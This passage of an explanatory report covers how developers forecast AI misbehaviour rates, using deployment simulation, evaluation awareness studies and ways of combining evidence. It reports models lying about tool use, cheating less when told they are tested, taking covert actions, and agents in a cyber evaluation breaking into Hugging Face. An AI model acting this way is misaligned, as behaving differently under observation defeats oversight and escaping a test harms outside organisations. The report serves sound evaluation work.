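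Bareinboim and Pearl also cover biased samples. Reweighting works if selection is unrelated to the outcome after accounting for the treatment and the measured variables. If selection depends on the outcome, no method recovers the true rate without stronger assumptions. Prompts that made an earlier version fail come close to this case, because the new version will often fail for the same reasons.

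A developer can use the theory to show that a transfer is invalid, but only if the diagram is right, and nobody has a diagram that covers everything users might do in open-ended conversation. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly points out that specifying a probability distribution over conversations doesn't show that future conversations will follow it. Evaluators still have to explain which population their test represents and why that population suits the intended use.

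### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A developer with production logs can avoid listing types at all. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take recent conversations, remove the last reply and have the new model write another. Because they sample the conversations uniformly, each type of request appears in roughly its real proportion, including types that nobody has named. They call the method deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

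1. Sample user messages from the current model's traffic, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Generate the next reply with the candidate model, in an environment as close to the product as possible.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grader prompt for every category of misbehaviour and calculate each category's rate, which serves as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

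They applied it to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The 20 categories ranged from hateful content to lying about the use of tools, and GPT-5 Thinking did the grading. The sample left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The forecasts therefore apply to only part of ChatGPT's traffic. Each forecast also covers a single reply, so it can't show how the user would have reacted.

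Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. The previous-rate baseline assumes that the rate stays the same from one model to the next. The other baseline uses Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and covers only the nine categories of disallowed content. It predicts rates for GPT-5.4 using the regression on logarithms described earlier, fitted separately for each category to data from three earlier models.

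### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was best at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 comparable cases (92%), while Challenging Prompts got it right in 7 (54%). Across all tracked categories with changes that large, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

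Part of the gap between 92% and 54% comes from one category, extremism. The models failed none of the extremism Challenging Prompts in any release, so that test couldn't predict a change there, which accounts for three of its six misses. Without extremism, the simulation would score 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 of 10. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 8 and Challenging Prompts 9, so neither did much better than guessing.

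Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The categories differ so much in frequency that getting their order roughly right produces a high correlation, and doubling every forecast wouldn't change it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, which is more informative. A typical forecast for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would therefore be about 7 or 15.

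This table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, as incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Simulation | Previous model's rate | Challenging Prompts | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | None | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | None | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | None | 35.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
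| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 | 11.4 |

The 0.7 for non-violent wrongdoing shows how a regression on hard prompts can go wrong. Earlier models had failed between 7.7% and 16.3% of these prompts, and GPT-5.4 failed 0.0%, so the fitted line was extrapolating far beyond its three points. It predicted that this misbehaviour would nearly disappear from production, but the real rate hardly changed. OpenAI may have fixed the known failures without changing much else, or the line may have been a poor fit.

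The simulation beat Challenging Prompts in 6 of the 9 categories but did not beat the previous-rate baseline overall. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. The simulation scored better than the baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would do better). Most of that loss came from fabricated facts, and without that category the simulation would have had the better average, so the comparison is far from settled. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer can't use that result directly because nobody knows before release which categories will change.

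The preregistered forecasts were also not fully prospective. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the production outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors in the baselines, and both corrections made the comparison less favourable to the simulation. They therefore don't treat the simulation's win over Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047) as confirmatory.

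### Where the errors came from

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 21 times too low. Using the previous model's rate as the forecast would have been about three times too low.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own production conversations as well as on those of GPT-5.2. If the simulation were perfect, running it on GPT-5.4's own conversations would reproduce the real rate, so any gap there comes from the simulated environment. The difference between the two runs comes from using the older model's conversations. The two effects multiply:

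actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / rate on own conversations) × (rate on own conversations / forecast)

A small error in a forecast can be the sum of two larger errors that partly cancel. For example, if the test environment made a failure look a third as common as it really is, and the use of old conversations made it look twice as common, the forecast would be two-thirds of the true rate.

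The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between its sampling pipeline and the product's, which it has since fixed. This is encouraging for the method because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. However, GPT-5.4's forecasts don't show how well the improved pipeline works.

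Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that keep changing, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A model asked to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated session was wrong 11.6% of the time at first. After they gave the simulator the original session, the matching version of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

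Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's logs, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. Old public conversations therefore seem good enough for a rough ranking of risks, at least for ChatGPT, the source of WildChat's conversations.

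### Models that recognise a test

Replaying real conversations also makes a model less likely to recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the condition that failure rates within a type are the same in testing and real use no longer holds, even if the prompts are otherwise well chosen.

GPT-5.2 could easily tell most tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked it to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of production conversations. OpenAI reports a figure of 5.1% for simulated conversations. The team also found that the model's reasoning mentioned oversight unprompted in 62% to 76% of cases in tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), compared with 0.12% in production.

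Newer models seem to be better at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models a mixture of test and real transcripts. Given a random transcript of each kind, the models had a probability of between 0.76 and 0.89 of ranking the test one as more test-like. In three companies' model families, the newest model did best. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose within months from almost nothing to near the level of American ones.

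Li and colleagues also found a limit to replaying conversations. Every judge found transcripts by Claude models more like real use than those by GPT or Gemini models, and the difference persisted even after the judging model rewrote up to the last nine messages. Traces of the original model remain in the earlier turns. This probably matters less to a company that replays its own models' conversations than to an outside evaluator who replays another company's.

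A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, and the evidence is mixed. In the clearest experiments, researchers tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that adding a sentence to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation greatly reduced a bias in the answers of almost all the models tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that a similar sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of runs on one task that tempts models to cheat. The sentence had almost no effect on the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the result very tentative, and a model that reads such a sentence may not react as it would to its own suspicion.

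*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites mixed results on whether statements about being tested in a model's reasoning affect its behavior. Knecht and colleagues inserted or removed such statements in the reasoning of open-weight models and saw at most small changes in their answers. Schoen and colleagues made similar changes and found that they altered how often models took covert actions.

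Models can also, unexpectedly, do worse in tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study from November that compared how six models behaved in a test of respecting warnings and in similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test cases and in 5% to 24% of real ones. According to the researchers, the most important factor was what the models thought the test measured. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly, but only 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real sessions, so part of the gap may have other causes.

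This rules out a standard correction, such as assuming that real failure rates are always higher than tested ones. A developer might try to estimate a correction from the test itself. Suppose the assistant seems to recognise 80% of the prompts asking for harmful help as tests, and fails on 4% of those and 19% of the rest, which averages to the 7% in the benchmark table. If it mistook only 5% of real requests for tests, its real failure rate would be 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 19%, or about 18%. But the prompts it recognised may have been easier for other reasons, in which case 18% is too high.

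The developer also can't reliably tell which prompts the assistant recognised as tests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, could distinguish tests from real chats using the internal activations of six open-weight models, but a judge found no mention of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts. The correlation between the internal signal and the stated awareness was below 0.19. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument", and measures it without claiming to remove it.

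Anthropic has made some tests more realistic by starting them from real internal transcripts, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company still thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Comparing the failure rate predicted from a test with the actual rate after release is probably the best check available, since it doesn't require knowing whether the model recognised the test.

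### Changes in users, system prompts and models

A forecast that was right at release can become wrong later. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) distinguishes distributional invalidity, where test inputs don't reflect the inputs in deployment, from temporal invalidity, where evaluators test at single points in time and miss what changes in between. Users can cause both even if the system stays the same. If the share of role-play in the running example doubles to 2% in July and everyday tasks fall to 95%, the prevalence rises from 0.15% to 0.215%, which breaches the assistant's 0.2% limit.

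The formula can separate this effect from others. Suppose the July log reviews give a failure rate of 0.30%, up 0.15 points from June. Applying June's failure rates to July's shares gives 0.215%, so the change in the mix of requests accounts for 0.065 points of the increase. The other 0.085 points come from higher failure rates within request types, which could be due to a new model, an edited system prompt or harder requests of the same type. The developer can replay June conversations with July's configuration. If the failure rate rises, the configuration is at least part of the cause. With log reviews as small as June's, though, the whole increase could be chance, so the developer should first read more conversations.

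The earlier finding that GPT-5 misbehaviour rates varied more within a deployment than between models applies to the typical category of misbehaviour. For the categories that varied most, the differences between models were larger. Williams and colleagues sampled traffic from a long period before each release, and they now suspect that the most recent traffic would have given better forecasts.

Recent traffic doesn't help when a release gives users something new to do. If version 4 could make payments, a replay of June's log would contain no requests to pay someone. The developer would need to write tests for payments and guess how often people will use the feature.

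### Failures too rare for a sample of real use

The best reason to use difficult tests is to find rare failures. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it continues to use red teams and targeted tests for rarer risks.

By the 3/n bound, a developer needs a sample of about 3 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once. The 700,000 conversations in the GPT-5.4 sample would have given about a 50% chance. Even then, one example may not be enough for anyone to notice a new problem. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten such kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which requires about 20 expected examples of each. The audit of 700,000 conversations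 could therefore only rule out new kinds that occur more than about 3 times in 100,000. Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure by the same method would take about 20 million conversations.

A targeted test can be far smaller than a sample of real traffic. Suppose the assistant fails only when a user asks for a certain kind of dangerous instruction. If one conversation in 100,000 contains such a request and the assistant complies with 10% of them, a tester who sends only these requests needs 29 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A traffic sample would need about 100,000 times as many conversations for the same chance.

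The transfer formula can then estimate prevalence from the 10% failure rate in the test and the share of such requests in the whole log, which a classifier puts at one in 100,000. Estimating this share takes far less data than observing the failures directly, because the requests are ten times as common as the failures. In the running example's month of a million conversations, the classifier should find about ten such requests, which would put the true share between about 0.5 and 1.8 in 100,000. The 10% is less certain, because 29 prompts give only a rough estimate and real requests may be easier or harder to resist than the tester's. Williams and colleagues suggest a related method, which samples more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is likely and corrects for this afterwards, but it can't find failures that no past conversation would trigger.

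Attackers can also quickly change the share of conversations that contain such requests. If someone posts a working prompt for the dangerous instructions on a popular forum, the share might rise from one conversation in 100,000 to one in 1,000 within days. The prevalence of the failure would then rise a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, and the developer could not have predicted this from last month's log. The 10% failure rate from the targeted test would still apply, so the developer could have calculated the damage in advance by assuming the request became common.

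## What is lost by combining late, and how shared errors mislead

Anyone who calculates a verdict from a set of records discards information, and no later step can put it back. Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality. If X is the true state of the system, Y the records and Z a verdict calculated from Y alone, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. An analyst who has all the records can always calculate the verdicts too, so in principle early combination never does worse than late combination.

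### Three near misses

The loss is greatest when several sources come close to raising an alarm. Suppose the benchmark, the red team and the log monitor each produce a score. Each source's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for sound versions and 1 for versions that breach the violation limit. Each source raises an alarm at a score of 1 or more. A new version scores 0.9 on all three, and the errors in the scores are independent.

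| What each team reports | Likelihood ratio per source | All three together | Probability of a breach, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No alarm" | 0.59 | 0.21 | 2% |
| The score, 0.9 | 1.49 | 3.3 | 27% |

The three verdicts make a breach look very unlikely, while the scores they came from make it nearly three times as likely as before.

The analyst can avoid this loss without the raw records. If each team had reported its likelihood ratio of 1.49, the analyst would have reached the same 27%. The likelihood ratios are enough when the sources' errors are independent given the true state, because they then contain all the information in the records about the claim. Otherwise, the analyst also needs to know how the errors are related.

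The theoretical case for early combination also depends on assumptions that real systems typically fail to meet. Castanedo calls a central processor that receives all the raw measurements theoretically optimal if the data are correctly aligned, each measurement is matched to the right object, and transfer times don't matter. Matching alone can be very hard. If a sensor detects five points in each of four successive frames, there are (5!)³, or about 1.7 million, ways to link the points into paths, and only one is right.

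AI developers can make matching much easier by recording a shared conversation identifier, but aligning the data remains a problem. In the running example, the naive failure rate of 3.7% came from complete records but was about 25 times too high because nobody had weighted them. Three honest verdicts, one each from the benchmark, red-team and monitoring data, would have misled the developer less.

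### What happened with mine detectors

Mine detection is a useful test of these arguments because the sensors measure different things. *Feature-level and decision-level fusion of noncoincidently sampled sensors for land mine detection* compared methods on data from a metal detector, a ground-penetrating radar and an infrared camera, which had sampled different points on the ground at a difficult test site with surrogate mines.

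| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Combining yes-or-no decisions | Not significantly better than the best single sensor |
| Combining decisions with each sensor's confidence | Significantly better than the individual sensors |
| Combining features | Significantly better than the individual sensors |

So decision-level fusion did badly only when the engineers discarded the confidence values. The results don't show that feature-level fusion beat decision-level fusion that kept them, which is also simpler to build.

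Combining yes-or-no decisions doesn't always work so badly. In *Sensor fusion performance gain for buried mine/UXO detection*, Marble, Mancuso and colleagues (2000) combined decisions from a ground-penetrating radar, a metal detector and a magnetometer, and cut the false alarm rate by a factor of two to three compared with single sensors. The reason may be that different kinds of harmless clutter set off different sensors. Liao, Nolte and Collins (2007) also worked on combining the decisions of existing mine detectors, an approach they describe as much simpler than designing an algorithm to fuse the sensors' raw data.

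The easiest improvement for an AI developer is probably to ask each team for a calibrated probability or a likelihood ratio along with its verdict. This recovers most of the information lost by combining late, provided the teams make different mistakes.

### How AI evaluations come to share errors

The sources of evidence about an AI system are often much more closely related than a radar and a metal detector, which work on different physical principles. This is because developers sensibly reuse material. They turn successful red-team attacks into benchmark prompts so that old failures don't return, and they build tests from production failures, as OpenAI did with its Challenging Prompts. They train the monitoring classifier on red-team transcripts, which are their best examples of attacks. They also use one language model to judge all three sources to keep the definition of a violation consistent.

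Two sources that reuse the same prompts can both report the same weakness. Sources that share a judge or training data can also share a blind spot, so that both pass the system. For example, if the classifier learned from the red team's transcripts, both may miss an attack technique the red team never thought of, and their agreement then reflects what the developer already knew to look for.

Suppose that, in the running example, 150 of the benchmark's 1,000 prompts came from the red team's earlier exercises and produced 12 of the benchmark's 20 failures, and that the team still uses the same techniques. The other 850 prompts produced 8 failures, or 0.94%, which is below the benchmark's 1% target, so the benchmark raises an alarm only because it includes the red team's prompts. The 12 failures are real, but they repeat evidence already in the red team's report.

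An analyst with the raw records can find this overlap by comparing the texts of the prompts, and can find a shared judge by checking the field that names the labeller. The verdicts alone show neither, because two fails look the same whether or not the tests are related. The rates of 2% and 30% don't reveal the overlap either.

A team that can't share its transcripts could still send digests of its prompts, the name and version of its judge, and the origin of its test material. Digests won't match if an attack has been paraphrased, and possibly nobody knows what the judge's developer trained it on. But a short statement of origin would still have exposed the 150 prompts.

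### The three alarms again

In the earlier Bayesian example, alarms from the benchmark, the red team and the log monitor, with likelihood ratios of 4, 3 and 5, raised the probability of a breach from 10% to 87%. If the red team's alarm only repeats the benchmark's, it adds nothing, so its ratio becomes 1. The odds are then 1/9 × 4 × 5 = 20/9, a probability of 69%. If the log monitor's alarm also repeats the benchmark's, the probability is 31%, the same as after the benchmark's alarm alone.

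Partial copying does nearly as much damage. Suppose the red team copies the benchmark's verdict for half of all versions and judges the other half independently, with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 25%. Overall, it still catches 60% of breaches and wrongly flags 20% of sound versions, as in the original example, so checking the red team on its own wouldn't reveal the copying. But once the benchmark has raised an alarm, the red team also raises one for 80% of breaching versions and 62.5% of sound ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.28.

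| Red team's verdict | Ratio of its alarm after a benchmark alarm | Probability of a breach after all three alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the benchmark's | 3 | 87% |
| Follows the benchmark's half the time | 1.28 | 74% |
| Repeats every benchmark alarm | 1 | 69% |

The correction also affects the decision. At 87%, holding the release made sense unless a needless delay was nearly seven times as bad as releasing a system in breach. At 69%, that threshold falls to about 2.2 times.

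Estimating the middle row from experience would take a long record. The developer in the earlier example had 25 past versions, and the benchmark alarm had gone off for three that breached the limit and three that didn't, so the adjusted ratio would be based on only those six cases. It is more practical to check which prompts, judges and training data the sources have in common, then treat sources that share most of their material as one.

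### Combining p-values without assuming independence

The same mistake can occur with significance tests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Suppose each source compares version 4 with version 3, and each gives a p-value of 0.04 against the hypothesis that version 4 is no worse. Fisher's method combines k independent p-values through the statistic

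−2 Σ ln pᵢ

which follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom if there is no effect. Here the statistic is 19.3 with 6 degrees of freedom, and the combined p-value is 0.0037. If all three sources had in fact run the same test on the same prompts with the same judge, the right answer would still be 0.04. Fisher's method would have overstated the evidence by a factor of 11.

Some rules remain valid however the tests depend on each other. The Bonferroni rule multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. Another doubles the average. They suit different patterns of evidence:

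| The three p-values | Fisher, if independent | Bonferroni | Twice the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.0037 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.001, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.67 |

Bonferroni works well when one source provides strong evidence and the others provide little. When all three provide moderate evidence, it gives a p-value of 0.12, which is higher than the p-value from any single test. A developer who had named one test as the main one before seeing the results could report its p-value of 0.04 without correction.

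E-values are an alternative to p-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if there is no effect, so large values are evidence of an effect. If there is no effect, the chance of getting 20 or more is at most 5%. The likelihood ratios in the alarm example are e-values. For a sound version, the benchmark gives a ratio of 4 with probability 15% and 0.47 with probability 85%, so the expected ratio is 1.

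An analyst can multiply e-values from independent sources, and the three alarms give 4 × 3 × 5 = 60. If the dependence is unknown, the analyst can average them instead, since the average of quantities with expected values of at most 1 also has an expected value of at most 1. The average here is 4, far below 20. Averaging loses a lot of evidence because an average can never exceed its largest component, so no number of moderate alarms will add up to strong evidence.

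None of these rules corrects a shared bias. If the judge misreads version 4's new way of refusing as compliance, all three p-values are wrong before anyone combines them.

Adding up the doubts in an assurance case has a similar drawback. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, point out that this gives very low confidence at the top of a large argument. With 20 sub-claims at 95% confidence each, for example, the doubts add up to 100%, so the guaranteed confidence is zero. Multiplying the confidences as if the sub-claims were independent still gives only 36%. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use, partly because neither accounts for why an argument has several sub-claims. When the sub-claims address the same concern in different ways, confidence ought to rise.

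### Two arguments for one claim

Safety engineers call this a multi-legged argument. Each leg supports the same claim with its own evidence and assumptions, so one may still hold if the other fails. The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain used two legs for the software in its protection system. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* finds that high confidence would be very hard to reach with an argument whose sub-claims must all hold, and suggests that several diverse sub-arguments might also improve confidence in claims about AI.

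Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, worked out the benefit for simple cases. Suppose a leg's evidence leaves a doubt of α even if its assumptions hold, and the assumptions fail with probability p. If the claim counts as false whenever the assumptions do, the doubt about it is at most

α(1 − p) + p

With α and p both at 10%, the doubt is 19%, so one leg gives 81% confidence. More evidence of the same kind reduces α but not p. A second leg with the same α and p helps because the claim loses all its support only if both sets of assumptions fail. If both fail with probability r, the doubt is at most α(1 − r) + r.

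| Chance that both sets of assumptions fail | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 10%, because they always fail together | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1%, as if independent | 89.1% |
| 0% | 90% |

The ceiling of 90% comes from Bloomfield and Littlewood's cautious assumption that two valid legs support the claim no better than one. If two valid legs made the claim certain, and the legs' assumptions failed independently, confidence would reach 97.2%. But Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt they would fail independently, because finding one false suggests that the engineers "do not understand things well" in general. They also cite a study of measurements of physical constants, which found overconfidence over more than a century despite checking by physicists around the world.

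In the running example, the frequency claim might have two legs, the log reviews and a deployment simulation. The reviews depend on the assumption that the sampled records are complete, and the simulation depends on the assumption that its environment matches the product. Either assumption could easily fail without the other. If both legs also rely on the same judge and the same definition of a violation, a mistake in the judging or the definition undermines both, and the developer gains much less from the second leg.

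### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a more detailed model and found stranger results. In their model, two legs of evidence support the claim that a system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. In the testing leg, engineers run thousands of tests and see no failures, but the oracle (the procedure that decides whether each output is correct) may be faulty and miss failures that occurred. In the verification leg, engineers prove that the system meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. They assume, pessimistically, that a faulty oracle never reports a failure and that any system passes verification against a wrong specification.

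In one example the legs work as intended. Each leaves a doubt of 12% on its own, and together they leave 4.5%.

In another example, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the system passes both verification and 4,602 tests. The remaining doubt is 0.022% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but 9.8%, more than 400 times as high, if the oracle is always wrong when the specification is. The test results and the prior doubt about the specification are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the shared errors. An oracle that an engineer wrote from the specification would be close to the second case.

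Favourable evidence can even reduce confidence. With another set of parameters and 10,006 tests without a failure, the model gives these results:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification only | 96.6% |
| Clean tests only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

Each leg raises confidence when used alone, but adding the successful verification to the clean tests raises the doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%.

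This happens because a system can pass verification either by meeting a correct specification or because the specification is wrong. In this example, verification against a correct specification is so strict that a system has only about a 0.85% chance of passing, whereas it always passes against a wrong one. A pass is therefore nearly 120 times as likely if the specification is wrong, and it raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.03% to nearly 4%. Under the model's assumptions, a wrong specification usually comes with a faulty oracle, so the pass also casts doubt on the clean tests, which had supplied most of the confidence.

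A perfect benchmark score can be evidence that the prompts leaked into the training data. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that this happened with version 4, which would then pass every prompt, a 10% chance that version 4 has improved to a failure rate of 0.1%, and an 80% chance that its failure rate is still about 1%. Version 4 then passes all 1,000 prompts. An improved version would do this 37% of the time, and a version with a 1% failure rate almost never would. The perfect score therefore raises the probability of a leak from 10% to about 73%. If the log monitor's classifier was trained on the same prompts, the developer should also be less reassured by a month with few alerts.

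Littlewood and Wright don't claim that real experts would hold beliefs like those in their example, which included near-certainty that the specification was correct. They also found that the reversal disappears in some circumstances. For instance, clean tests can't lower confidence in a claim that the system never fails. A developer should ask whether a broken test would be more likely than a safe system to produce an unusually good result, but shouldn't routinely discount good results.

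### Agreement between language models

Using several language models as judges may not correct the errors of one. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, a review of how systems can adapt their reliance on language models, warn that models can make similar errors when they share an underlying model, training data or context. Estimates of reliability based on their agreement are then too high. In one study they cite, every model tested underestimated the same property of candidate molecules, so no reweighting of the models' predictions could remove the error.

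In a 2023 experiment, GPT-4 wrote plans for rearranging blocks and then checked them. A separate program applied the task's rules exactly to determine which plans were correct.

| | GPT-4 approved | GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 55 valid plans | 54 | 1 |
| 45 invalid plans | 38 | 7 |

Of all the plans, 55% were valid, compared with 59% of the 92 that GPT-4 approved. An approval had a likelihood ratio of only 1.16, so it was almost no evidence that a plan was valid, but nobody could have known this from the approvals alone. Newer models may be better checkers, and the same method can test whether they are.

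Samani and Atkeson recommend measuring each model's errors against a reference on common inputs before relying on the models' agreement. The developer in the running example would have people label one set of conversations, then compare every judge with those labels. If two judges each miss 10% of violations independently, they will both miss about 1%. If they both miss the same 8%, the second judge adds very little. The reference has to come from outside the group of models, because a third model may make the same mistakes.

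### One break-in, several counts

Different sources can report the same event, just as they can share the same error. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. In August, OpenAI and METR both published reports on it. Hundreds of agents had taken part and exchanged messages.

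This event could enter a developer's evidence several times. It is both an evaluation failure and a security incident with a real victim. It may have set off alarms in more than one monitoring system, and it could later become a benchmark scenario. An incident database that takes entries from both companies could list it twice, especially since the first disclosure didn't name the source of the attack. If three teams report alarms, an analyst who multiplies their likelihood ratios will treat one break-in as three independent findings.

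Hundreds of agents that exchange messages don't provide hundreds of independent observations, so the share that joined an attack doesn't estimate how often an isolated agent would attack someone. AISI's cyber test had a similar problem because most of its 19 unsanctioned actions belonged to one sustained effort.

The break-in should count differently for different claims. This one case is enough to disprove a claim that OpenAI's agents can't escape a test environment and harm an outside organisation. It should also be counted once in a tally of real incidents, but not as a failure in the failure rate for customers' conversations, because no customer's conversation caused it.

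A developer can keep these uses separate by giving every event one identifier and recording where it began, whom it affected and which tests later reused it. An analyst could then count the break-in as an incident, exclude it from the production rate, and recognise a benchmark scenario based on it as a repeat. Each team would have to include the identifier in its report, even if the only other thing it reported was a verdict.
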